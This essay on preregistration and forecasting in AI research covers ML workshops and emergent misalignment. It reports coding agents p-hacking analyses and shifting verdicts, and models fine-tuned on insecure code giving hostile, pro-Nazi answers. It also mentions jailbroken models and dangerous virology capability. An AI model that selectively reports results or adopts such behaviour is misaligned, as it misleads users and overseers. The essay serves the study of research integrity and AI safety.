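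Experiments on more recent agents give mixed results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In some runs, they told the agents to choose the defensible analysis whose result was closest to the hypothesis. The estimates barely changed. The share that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, with overlapping confidence intervals. Claude Code nevertheless reversed its verdict on the hypothesis, mainly by planning less explicitly, not by loosening a criterion it had already stated. This favours registration, because an agent that had to state its decision rule first would have less room to change its verdict without changing its estimates.

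*Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that leading agents refused to select results in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. It concludes that an agent's caution cannot provide a statistical guarantee, and proposes a method for detecting and correcting the selection from outside the agent.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two AI-run research projects. Reviewers read all the code and raw model calls and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Some collaborators objected that settling on a negative result too early is a similar fault. Two projects are too few to establish what agents usually do, but they show that an agent free to search does not always look for a positive result.

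An honest agent can still produce a misleading result if the user unintentionally asks for one. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code data on 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest finding, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). Ten unrelated variables would make 45 pairs, and if the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 58%. The agent called its analysis exploratory and said it had tried every pair, so a careful reader could discount the finding, but readers would not see that warning if someone copied only the correlation into a paper.

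Automation could also make searches easier to detect, because software can record every run as it happens. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for faults in research by the two systems. Given only the finished papers, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the logs and code. A complete log would also show how much an agent had explored before registering its plan, provided the software wrote the log automatically and the researchers had not run the same search elsewhere.

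## Trials of advance registration among machine learning researchers

At three workshops between 2019 and 2021, machine learning researchers tried to reduce selective reporting by having reviewers accept papers before anyone ran the experiments. The organisers called the format pre-registration, but because reviewers judged every plan, it was a form of registered report.

### The workshops

Machine learning researchers first tried advance registration in a small trial at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2019. The abstract for the next workshop, *The pre-registration experiment* at NeurIPS 2020, calls that trial successful but doesn't say how many teams took part or what they found. The 2020 organisers complained that the field rewarded whoever beat the best published benchmark score. They said teams left failed experiments out of their papers, so other teams wasted time repeating them.

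The website of the 2021 workshop, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, describes the procedure in the most detail. Authors submitted a proposal of up to five pages by 19 September 2021. They could not include experimental results, so reviewers judged the argument for the idea and whether the planned experiment could prove or disprove it. The organisers announced their decisions on 22 October. Authors presented their plans in December and had until 7 May 2022 to submit a full paper. In a second review, reviewers checked whether authors had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the plan. The invented team could have followed this procedure if it had left its pilot results out of the proposal.

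PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), a volume of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, contains 23 full papers from teams that returned with results. The 2021 website lists ten accepted proposals. A second volume of results followed, with a *Preface* by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2022), but the website does not say how many of the ten teams finished. The organisers' web pages leave most of the other basic figures out too:

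| Workshop | Proposals accepted | Full papers with results | Negative results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCV 2019 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| NeurIPS 2020 | not stated | 23 | not stated |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 10 | not stated | not stated |

The missing figures matter because the workshops promised a healthy mix of positive and negative results. Suppose that reviewers accepted 30 proposals in 2020 and that 9 of the 23 completed papers reported negative results (the 30 and the 9 are invented). Negative results would then make up 39% of the completed papers. If the seven missing teams had all abandoned experiments that failed, the share across all 30 would be 53%, and the workshop would have reproduced part of the bias it was meant to remove. The missing teams might instead have done well and preferred to publish at the main conference. Proposals were non-archival, which normally leaves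 authors free to publish the finished work elsewhere.

Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the series ended. The abstract for the 2021 NeurIPS event, *The pre-registration workshop*, cites requests to repeat the event as a sign of strong interest, yet the website shows no later edition. A shortage of reviewers is an unlikely cause, because the website lists 70, seven for every accepted proposal. A shortage of proposals is more plausible. The 2021 workshop accepted ten, fewer than half the number of papers completed after the 2020 workshop, and at least three of the ten teams included an author from the 2020 volume. The format may have appealed only to a small group of researchers. But the reviewers may also have been stricter in 2021, and the website does not say how many proposals they rejected.

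The workshops had little influence on the later debate. Gundersen wrote in 2021 that he could find no registered reports on AI, but he had searched journals and overlooked the first NeurIPS workshop. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) wrote that the workshops of 2019 and 2021 had apparently led to no publications and no change in practice, but they did not mention the 23 papers from 2020.

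### Six students and two forms

In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) tried plain preregistration, which needs no reviewers. They designed it for studies in which researchers train a model to predict an outcome, such as depression in teenagers, from other data. Researchers usually divide such data into training, validation and test sets. They fit several models to the training set, choose one using the validation set, and then use the test set once to estimate how well it will do on new cases. If they dislike the test score, adjust the model and test it again, the new score is likely to be too optimistic.

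A team can also make its model look better through its choice of question. In earlier work that Hofman and colleagues describe, researchers predicted how many times people would re-post a message on social media. When they asked only whether a message would get at least 10 re-posts, the model was right almost 100% of the time, because very few messages get that many. When they asked for the number of re-posts, the model explained about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result without misusing the test set.

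Hofman and colleagues therefore ask researchers to register twice. Before training, researchers fill in a form that defines the problem: the research question, the outcome, the predictors, how they will construct and transform the data, how they will measure success, and which simpler methods they will compare the model with. They may inspect individual variables beforehand, but not how the predictors relate to the outcome. After training and validation, but before testing, they fill in a second form that describes the finished model and its settings, and state whether they have already seen the test data and what they have changed since the first form.

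Neither form includes the score that researchers expect on the test set. The form they fill in before testing would be a natural place for this prediction, since by then they have a validation score to base it on.

To see how people would use the forms, Hofman and colleagues held 90-minute video sessions with six PhD students who did machine learning research. Each had to predict depression using a 2016 survey of American high school seniors. There were 24 possible predictors, such as hours of television and sleep, and 12 possible outcomes, such as agreement that life often seems meaningless. The PhD students received the training data in advance with the outcomes shuffled, so they could get to know the variables but not find out which ones predicted depression.

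Several students struggled to commit to one plan. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, predicting either a category or a number, but settled on categories. Hofman and colleagues had to remind several students to choose, and thought that without the form some would probably have tried both versions and kept whichever worked better. Another student registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the average and kept to it, despite coming to prefer the most common answer while building the model.

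At the end, the interviewers asked the students what they would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan and not report scores from repeated tests. The other three described steps such as changing the model's settings and testing again, which would have biased the estimate unless they reported every attempt.

These sessions show that the problem exists among trained researchers, but they are weak evidence that the forms solve it. No group worked without the forms, and the interviewers' reminders also influenced the participants. Three of the six participants would have gone back to the test data, even though they had just filled in both forms and heard the reasons for them. With so few participants, that result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the study, concedes in her blog post *Exploring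 pre-registration for predictive modeling* that registration alone may not prevent the error. She calls the practice an honour system and warns readers not to treat it as a stamp of good science. One student suggested that software record what researchers do during data preparation and training, so that others could check it against the plan.

### A plan dated before the preprint

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law. They used an index that combines many benchmark scores to measure how far each paper's model was behind the best one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

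Most papers do not give a testing date. For these, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed, as they had registered, that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap falls from 14.84 points if they assume no delay to 3.83 if they assume a year. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and could be scored, the median gap is 3.52. If the plan fixed the 180 days before anyone had calculated a gap, they could not have chosen that figure for its result.

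Their statement about the registration does not establish that order, because they say only that the registry time-stamped the plan before they posted the preprint. The first public version appeared on 5 May 2026, so the statement would also be true if they had registered the plan on 4 May, after all the analysis. Gringras and Salahshoor write elsewhere in the paper that the purpose was to commit to their tests before looking at the data, and nothing suggests otherwise. But to verify this, a reader has to compare the date in the registry with the dates of the data. Most of the records came from a March 2026 copy of a publications database, so a registry entry older than that copy would be much better evidence than one that is only older than the preprint.

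The registration also lets readers compare the study with its original plan. Gringras and Salahshoor had registered a plan to have one language model select and code the papers, but they used another that cost about 7% as much. They reported checks of the replacement against human coders and other models. They had also predicted that papers with negative conclusions about AI would use models further behind the best available, and reported that the data did not support this.

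Their main hypothesis, that the median gap would differ from zero, was much safer. They compared each model with the best one available, so very few gaps could be negative. As they admit, this test was almost bound to succeed, whereas a prediction of the gap's size could have failed.

### Unplanned discoveries

The fullest debate about requiring registration comes from research on language technology. Van Miltenburg and colleagues argued for registration in 2021. Søgaard and colleagues responded with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who supports it, and Socart, who doubts it. They assume that reviewers would assess the plans.

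Socart objects that many projects begin with curiosity about a model and no hypothesis. His example is a 2019 study of multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages. The study found that the model could transfer what it learned in one language to another, even between different scripts, and did so best between languages with similar structures. Socart doubts that the researchers could have foreseen which similarities would matter. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who similarly say that the most important hypotheses in their own work came from looking at the data.

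Zeny replies that such work is exploratory and would not need registration. One of Hofman and colleagues' students worried that he could not have registered an earlier study of how language models behave, then realised that it had been exploratory too. Van Miltenburg and colleagues add that researchers who find a pattern in existing data can register a follow-up study, such as one that tests the model on a newly collected test set.

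This answers the objection to a rule that covers only confirmatory claims, but two difficulties remain. If registered papers gain prestige, supervisors may steer students towards safe hypotheses that they can register, which Zeny would welcome. Researchers can also present an exploratory result as confirmatory by finding an old paper that happened to predict it and claiming that they set out to test that paper's hypothesis. Clinical trials have a clear deadline for registration, before the first patient receives treatment, but language researchers mostly reuse public datasets and may know the data long before they write a plan. Thomas and colleagues propose registering plans for models that do not exist yet, which would give language researchers a comparable deadline.

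Søgaard and colleagues also want researchers to be able to relabel a confirmatory study as exploratory. In their example, Ann and Bob both expect one training technique to beat its rivals, and both find that a rival does better on three datasets. Ann publishes this as if she had expected it. Bob keeps adding datasets until his favourite wins. Ann misreports her hypothesis, but her finding is sound, while Bob's is misleading. If Ann can relabel her study without penalty, she doesn't need to misreport anything, and Bob has less reason to keep adding datasets.

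### Delay and scooping

Gundersen acknowledges that registered reports are slow. He thinks they may not suit novel ideas, because he considers publishing those quickly more important than evaluating them rigorously. Van Miltenburg and colleagues see the slower pace as an advantage, because a team whose plan a journal has accepted can take its time without worrying that a rival will publish first. They also argue that reviewers can stop a flawed experiment before it uses computing power.

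Socart answers that early review saves computing but not labour, since the reviewers are researchers too. Zeny calls this an oversimplification, because commenting on an early draft takes far less time than writing a full paper, and reviewers who return for the results can read the finished paper faster. Even the 33-day wait at the 2021 workshop would be long for a team whose experiment takes a week. Plain preregistration has no such wait, and van Miltenburg and colleagues say that in their experience it adds little work, partly because the plan serves as an early draft of the paper.

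Socart's better argument is about rivals. Researchers in fast fields sometimes rush out a weak paper to claim an idea, which van Miltenburg and colleagues hope registration will discourage. But registering a plan takes less work than writing a weak paper, so it could become an even quicker way to claim an idea. If Bob registers a public plan, Ann may drop the same idea, and if Bob then never runs the experiment, nobody will. If the rules let others pursue the idea, a laboratory with more computing power could copy Bob's plan and finish first. Keeping plans private prevents copying, but two teams may then unknowingly run the same experiment. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept this duplication, because two independent studies with similar results show that a finding is robust.

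### The cost of writing up failures

Journals that accept plans before results would publish more failures, and Socart doubts that most of these would be worth reading. Machine learning papers typically claim that a technique can help with some task, and one good demonstration is enough to support this. A single failed attempt is weak evidence that the technique does not help, because that claim covers every implementation and dataset. Zeny replies that papers reporting successes often overstate their findings too, and that her point is only that reviewers should not judge a study more harshly for a negative result.

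A registered plan can make a failure more informative by stating which narrower claim the failure would refute. If the invented team's three models showed no rise in misleading medical answers, that would be evidence against a rise of 8 points in those models under that training, provided the experiment was precise enough to detect one. It would not show that dishonest habits never spread.

The write-up still takes time, which was one of Aaron Scher's main doubts about a registry for AI safety experiments. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, he hoped that published failures would keep researchers from repeating one another's work. He also thought automated researchers might one day read thousands of such reports to forecast how AI systems will behave, which no person could do.

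Scher also saw several drawbacks. Readers learn almost nothing from a failed attempt unless they trust that the team was competent, so someone would have to review the entries, and the people best qualified might have better uses for their time. Some safety research is private and would never appear. Authors would also gain little from writing up a failure for a venue that their colleagues did not respect, so the registry would work only if many researchers joined. Scher suggested easier steps, such as having prominent researchers argue publicly for publishing negative results, or giving small grants to people who write them up. A grant pays directly for the work of writing up a failure, but unlike a registry it does not reveal the studies that nobody wrote up.

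Scher's registry would need a partner journal, and the planned alignment journal seems unlikely to become one. It has announced no registered reports, and an organiser called them a low priority, comparing them to registering numerical calculations in mathematics. The journal also does not yet plan to publish replications of empirical work.

### Engineering work

Much machine learning research consists of building a system and adjusting it until it works. The developers of a new training method, for example, may have no hypothesis except that it will outperform the old one. Gundersen says that registered reports add nothing to research whose purpose is to find hypotheses. But he rejects the broader argument that AI research is too theoretical to need registration, because a survey he helped conduct found that 81% of the research at top AI conferences was experimental.

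Van Miltenburg and colleagues also wrote questions for engineering papers, such as what the researchers will vary, how they will measure the quality of the output and which parameter settings they will use. The settings are hard to specify in advance because engineers usually find them by trial and error. Hofman and colleagues' forms largely avoid this problem, since researchers don't have to describe the model until they have finished building it. Van Miltenburg and colleagues similarly suggest registering only the human evaluation of a system's output, or the analysis of its errors. Registration suits engineering work reasonably well if it covers only the final evaluation.

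How much advance registration helps depends on how many choices remain open. Hofman and colleagues note that a standard benchmark settles many of them in advance, which makes a plan easier to write but leaves less for it to prevent. They expect registration to help most where researchers can't easily get new data. A company that runs its model on fresh data every day will eventually discover that a test score was too optimistic, while researchers who run a single academic study may never find out.

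### A requirement for risky studies only

Søgaard and colleagues conclude that venues should require registration only where society can tolerate little risk, as with systems that support medical or legal decisions. Reviewers would have to approve the plan before researchers started the project, and researchers would submit the results afterwards, ideally to the same reviewers. A venue could reject a confirmatory paper in a high-risk area for being unregistered, but researchers could still publish the work if they labelled it exploratory. Søgaard and colleagues suggest that training very large language models might also need registration, because other researchers can't easily repeat it.

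One proposal would merge registration with ethics review. Ethics review usually happens after the experiment, when reviewers can no longer change the design and the authors may already have posted a preprint. This is probably the most workable of the proposals for mandatory registration, because it would leave most research unaffected and delay only the work in which mistakes could do the most harm.

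Søgaard and colleagues, however, are mainly concerned that people will act on a false positive, such as a medical system that seems to work but does not. They acknowledge that efforts to prevent false positives also tend to suppress true ones. This is a serious drawback in tests for dangerous behaviour, where missing a real danger may be worse than a false alarm. The exemption for exploratory work would reduce this problem if reviewers took exploratory warnings seriously. Ethics reviewers would decide which studies count as high-risk, which Søgaard and colleagues concede is hard to determine.

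## AI results that were forecast before they were known

Ethics reviewers looking for high-risk studies would probably have passed over the experiment that revealed emergent misalignment, because the researchers were not testing for anything dangerous. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and wanted to know whether it could report this habit. It could, and Evans recalled in a June 2025 interview with Daniel Filan that the model also rated itself as poorly aligned with human values. To check whether this rating was accurate, Betley asked it open-ended questions, such as whom it would invite to dinner, and some of its answers named leading Nazis.

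Betley and colleagues released their study as a preprint in February 2025, and *Nature* published it in 2026. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. On eight questions unrelated to coding, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model practically never did in thousands of attempts. The effect almost vanished when the team trained on secure code instead. It also mostly vanished when the code was insecure but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class.

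### A survey with the real results hidden in a list

The team found this effect by accident, so they could not have registered a prediction of it, but they could still ask people who had not heard about it. Evans, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Emergent Misalignment*, says that before releasing the paper they gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real results mixed in among other plausible ones, and asked how surprising or expected each would be. Overall, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility towards humans.

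Hiding the real results in a list was a good idea, because someone asked to rate how surprising a single result is can guess from the request that it is probably strange.

Little information about the survey is public, however. Evans told Filan that the respondents were AI researchers and safety researchers, and in a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he called it "a little survey". Neither description includes the number of respondents, the scale they used or whether the team had registered the survey. The supplement to the *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, claims that the machine learning community has generally found the results surprising and that, to the authors' knowledge, nobody had predicted them, but it does not cite the survey as evidence.

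Those details affect how much the survey can show. If 8 of 10 respondents had been surprised, the true share among similar researchers could be from about 49% to 94%. With 80 of 100, the range would be 71% to 87%. The rating scale matters because "highly surprising" might mean a probability of one in ten, which is 3.3 bits of surprise, or one in a thousand, which is 10 bits.

Readers would also want the ratings for the made-up results. People tend to find specific outcomes unlikely, and a model praising Hitler after training on bad code is a very specific outcome. If the respondents rated the false results almost as surprising as the real one, the survey would mainly show that they doubted any detailed description.

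### "Of course, we all expected that"

Within days of the announcement, a Twitter user wrote that the result seemed straightforward, since the team had deliberately trained the model to act against human interests. Evans replied that the surveyed researchers, who did not know the results, had not expected them. The user accepted this but said he disagreed with the researchers.

thezvi concluded that most people who claimed to have expected the result were misreporting their earlier state of mind, and that the survey proved it. That goes too far. The survey is good evidence against the claim that everybody knew, but it cannot show what any particular person outside it had believed. Some people did have relevant expectations. Colin Fraser, for example, had predicted that tampering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. He said that he was surprised all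 the same, and thezvi gave him only a little credit, because so broad a prediction would have fitted many other results. Another commenter said he would have expected a general loss of ability and a tendency to volunteer hacking advice, which is a more precise forecast and a wrong one. Unfortunately, he stated it only after he knew the answer.

### What the *Nature* referees made of the surprise

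The peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* records a disagreement about how surprising the finding was. Referee 1 called the step from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising" because the two look so different, and took it as a sign that the alignment of language models is more fragile than people had believed. The referee also complained that the authors hardly discussed their hypotheses until the end, which made it hard to tell what each experiment was meant to test. The authors responded by reorganising the results around the hypotheses. This makes the argument easier to follow, but hypotheses written into a revision can't show what the authors expected before the experiments.

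Referee 2 changed position between rounds. In the first report, the referee called the observations original but of questionable significance, and described the subject as "an unexpected generalisation effect". In the second, the referee argued that the effect was not surprising, because a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues had already found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether the model refuses requests. If refusal depends on one direction, a narrow dataset might well switch it off everywhere. The referee wrote that the paper's scientific value seemed to rest entirely on its being a "surprise discovery".

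Referee 2 may have thought harder about the earlier study, which the first report had mentioned in passing. "Unexpected" may also have meant only that the people training the model would not intend the effect. But hindsight bias would look the same, and nobody can tell these explanations apart without a forecast made before the preprint.

Neither referee mentioned the survey, which would have answered only part of the objection. It shows that researchers had not expected the effect, but Referee 2 claimed that the effect followed from a published result, and researchers can easily overlook such implications. Asking people who knew the refusal study well would have been a better test. The authors came close to this with an anecdote, saying that Arditi had since written a follow-up to their work without suggesting that his own earlier finding explained it.

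Betley and colleagues had a stronger reply in their data, from models they had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. Evans told Filan that these "jailbroken" models very rarely gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions. The model trained on insecure code still refused most requests for things like bomb recipes. The refusal study is about models that help malicious users, whereas Betley and colleagues were studying a model that became malicious without being asked to.

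Referee 1 recommended acceptance, but Referee 2 still had substantial reservations and asked for a clearer theory, an analysis of the mechanism and tests of possible defences. A fuller survey would not have provided any of these, so even conclusive evidence that experts were surprised might not have persuaded this referee.

### Questions picked by hand

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team had selected because they brought out the behaviour. To check whether the effect extended beyond those eight, the team registered another 48, on which about 6% of answers were misaligned. The 48 questions cover creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans and medical advice, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), which reused them.

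Selecting the questions therefore more than tripled the headline figure. Referee 2 pointed to the drop and added that on models other than GPT-4o, the registered questions gave rates of around 3% or less. The authors replied that the later GPT-4.1 gave much higher rates on the same questions. They also said that the effect's exact size was not very important, since it varies with the model and the prompt, and that their main contribution was to show that the effect exists. An online critic objected that the team never disclosed how it chose the eight questions. By this critic's reading of the paper, the registered questions gave 5.7% for the model trained on insecure code and 5.2% for the jailbroken one. If so, those questions barely distinguish the two models, and the argument that the models differ depends on the eight chosen questions and on separate benchmarks.

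Evans told Filan that the team had picked some of the more colourful answers for its figures, although it posted many more online. This selection matters for the survey because the Hitler answers were among those that surprised respondents most. A model that names Nazis in one answer out of a hundred fits the same short description as a model that does so every time. Forecasters need to know how often a behaviour occurs as well as what it is, or the most lurid examples may determine how surprised they are.

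Later studies have made the rate harder to interpret. According to the *Nature* supplement, GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. The team discarded answers below 50 for coherence and counted the remaining answers below 30 for alignment as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single rate of this kind depends on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour.

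*Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports an experiment with harmless training data. After fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, as did 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after fine-tuning on a taste for toilet humour and similar things. An earlier study had reported 4.0% after training on malicious code. Low rates are therefore not clear evidence that a model has generalised from malice, which was what had seemed so strange. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle. Its models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but these differed in length from the bad ones. When the experimenters matched the lengths, the models recovered less easily.

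The survey did not ask about any of this. A reviewer in early 2025 could reasonably have concluded from it that researchers in the field did not expect such an effect, and that existing safety checks probably did not test for one. She would have needed the registered questions and replications to learn how large or robust the effect was.

### GPT-4's coding score

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said that it had registered predictions of the model's coding performance before training finished, using only information available before training began. The predictions were largely correct.

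The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI measured the pass rates of smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted a curve of the form

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are positive constants estimated from the smaller models. The left side is zero when a model always succeeds and grows as it fails more often. As an invented example, suppose the left side is 1.0 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 37%, and halves with each tenfold increase in computing power. A thousandfold increase then halves it three times, to 0.125, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 88%.

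OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, presumably because the smaller models failed them so consistently that there was no trend to extrapolate. It divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report's graph shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

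OpenAI published this prediction alongside the result and kept the record itself, so readers have to trust the company about when it made the prediction. Still, the forecast was numerical, came with a method, and could easily have been wrong.

The same method would probably have missed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, because Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini and very little on the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI cautioned that some abilities remained hard to predict, giving the example of a task on which larger models had been doing steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. It said it hoped to register predictions for more abilities before future training runs, partly for safety. Such forecasts would be most useful to reviewers of hazardous findings if they covered dangerous abilities and if someone outside the company held the record.

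### Developers who expected to save time

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 whose result surprised nearly everyone who had forecast it. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools.

Before the experiment, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. METR also asked outside experts. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. The tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI than without it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

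These forecasts are much easier to use than the ratings in the emergent misalignment survey. The forecasters predicted the same quantity that METR measured, so a reader can see how far off they were and in which direction. The forecasts also make it implausible to claim that experts had always known AI would slow such programmers down. Doing the tasks did little to correct the developers' own mistaken expectation. They still believed afterward that AI had saved them 20% of their time, so a team that had asked only for their impressions would have reported that the prediction was correct.

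METR's February 2026 update complicates the lesson. In a second round with newer tools, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR did not trust these figures and thought the true benefit was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some stayed out of the study and others held back the tasks they most wanted help with.

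The original forecasts were still wrong despite the update, because they were about the tools of early 2025. But the update shows that a surprising result can quickly go out of date. A reader who had learned from the first trial that AI slows experts down, but had forgotten the date of the result, would have been misled within a year.

### A virology test that AI passed early

Forecasters can also estimate in advance how a future AI result would change a risk. From December 2024 to February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. When asked to suppose that a language model matched a team of top virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems, the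 median expert raised the estimate to 1.5%.

Most participants thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, testing with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's model o3 had already reached it.

A reviewer who received that test result could have seen from earlier records that most of these experts had expected it at least five years later. The records also included how much the experts had said such a result should worry them, before they had any reason to defend an earlier opinion. Taken literally, those answers meant that the estimated risk should rise fivefold.

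These figures may not be quite literal estimates of the risk once a model passes the test. Someone who expects AI to pass in the 2030s may imagine that it will also be far better at everything else by then. If a model passes early, without those other improvements, the same person might reasonably choose a figure below 1.5%. The test might also be a poor guide to what people can do with a model's help. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus, some with language models and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with language models and 7% of those with only the internet completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The novices with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful benefit. It also tested models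 that are now more than a year old.

The experts were badly wrong about the date, but their judgement of the danger remains untested. Epidemics of this kind are so rare that a few years without one could not show whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. Even at 1.5%, the chance of no such epidemic in five years is about 93%.

### Prediction evaluations

The forecasters in these cases were either outside experts or a company judging its own success. Under Chan's proposal for prediction evaluations, described earlier, a regulator would instead examine how well a developer can predict its own model's results.

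The regulator first builds new tests that cover the same category of task as the developer's own but with more varied inputs. For example, if the developer has tested whether the model can help make certain chemical weapons, the new tests might cover different ones. The developer's staff then read a detailed description of the tests and predict whether the model will succeed at each one. They do this in a monitored environment where they can't run the tests. If the developer runs the tests itself afterwards, someone has to make sure it doesn't adjust the results to match its predictions.

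A developer could cheat and score perfectly by running the tests in secret. To prevent this, Chan suggests describing only some of the tests, limiting the time or computing power available for the predictions, or restricting access to the model. But if the restrictions are too tight, even a developer that understands its model well will fail.

Chan's benchmark for poor understanding, prediction accuracy near 50%, only works if the model succeeds at about half the tests. If the model fails 90% of them, a developer who predicts failure every time will score 90% without understanding anything. Chan also suggests a better comparison, in which the regulator gives the same questions to a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size, and checks whether the developer scores higher.

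Underestimating a dangerous ability can also do more harm than overestimating it, because the developer may release a model that it should have held back. But if the regulator penalises underestimates more heavily, developers will learn to predict danger in every case. Chan therefore proposes judging the reasoning behind the predictions too, or looking for developers who consistently overestimate.

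Chan says he is unsure whether the scheme is worthwhile. A regulator with doubts about a model could skip the predictions and run more tests. Perhaps nobody can predict such results well, in which case testing individual developers would reveal little. He recommends that developers try the method internally first, where the stakes are low and they have less reason to cheat.

### How well anyone can predict AI research

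The first measurements since then partly support Chan's worry. In a 2025 test by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, forecasters read two competing research ideas and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A language model that the team had trained for the task and given access to earlier papers was right 64.4% of the time. Leading models without such training did no better than chance.

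In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set forecasters a task much closer to the invented study. They had to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery, more common. The more than 5,000 forecasting questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one bad option, for each kind of misbehaviour. A rise counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training causes in the same model.

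For the final test, Chen and colleagues held back the five strongest models and some of the datasets. Forecasters therefore had to use results from weaker models to predict those of stronger ones, as a safety team has to do before it trains a new system.

The main score, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case with a rise than to a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation of the two groups scores 1. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they gave a probability after reading 100 training examples. Models did worse than chance when they forecast how training would affect themselves.

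Chen and colleagues then split the problem into parts. One language model inspects the dataset, and another rates how coherently the dataset pushes towards a given misbehaviour and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often the given misbehaviour appeared in earlier training runs and how often the untrained model chose the bad answers. This method scored 0.80. It relied almost entirely on the breadth rating, which suggests that the most useful question about a dataset is whether it teaches a generally bad character.

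The method's Brier score, or average squared error, was 0.134. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, while a forecaster who knew that about 22% of the test cases showed a rise and always answered 22% would score about 0.17. The method is therefore informative, but only modestly better than a good base rate.

The invented team could use such a forecast as an easy comparison for its own. If a program given only the fee-hiding conversations assigned a high probability to wider dishonesty, a positive result would surprise a reviewer less, whatever the team had predicted. The reviewer should not rely too heavily on such a forecast yet. The questions were multiple-choice, and when Chen and colleagues used the same signals to filter training data, they saw clear improvements on such questions but little in open-ended conversations. The forecasting models may also have been trained on text about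 emergent misalignment. Success in 2026 therefore does not mean that a similar program could have predicted the original discovery, or could predict the next unfamiliar one.

### Which forecasts people hear about

These cases don't show that experts are usually wrong about AI, because forecasts get more attention when the results are surprising. If respondents to the emergent misalignment survey had called the results predictable, Evans would have had little reason to include the survey in his announcement. METR's forecasts became famous because they got the direction of the effect wrong, and the virology forecast because AI passed the test so early.

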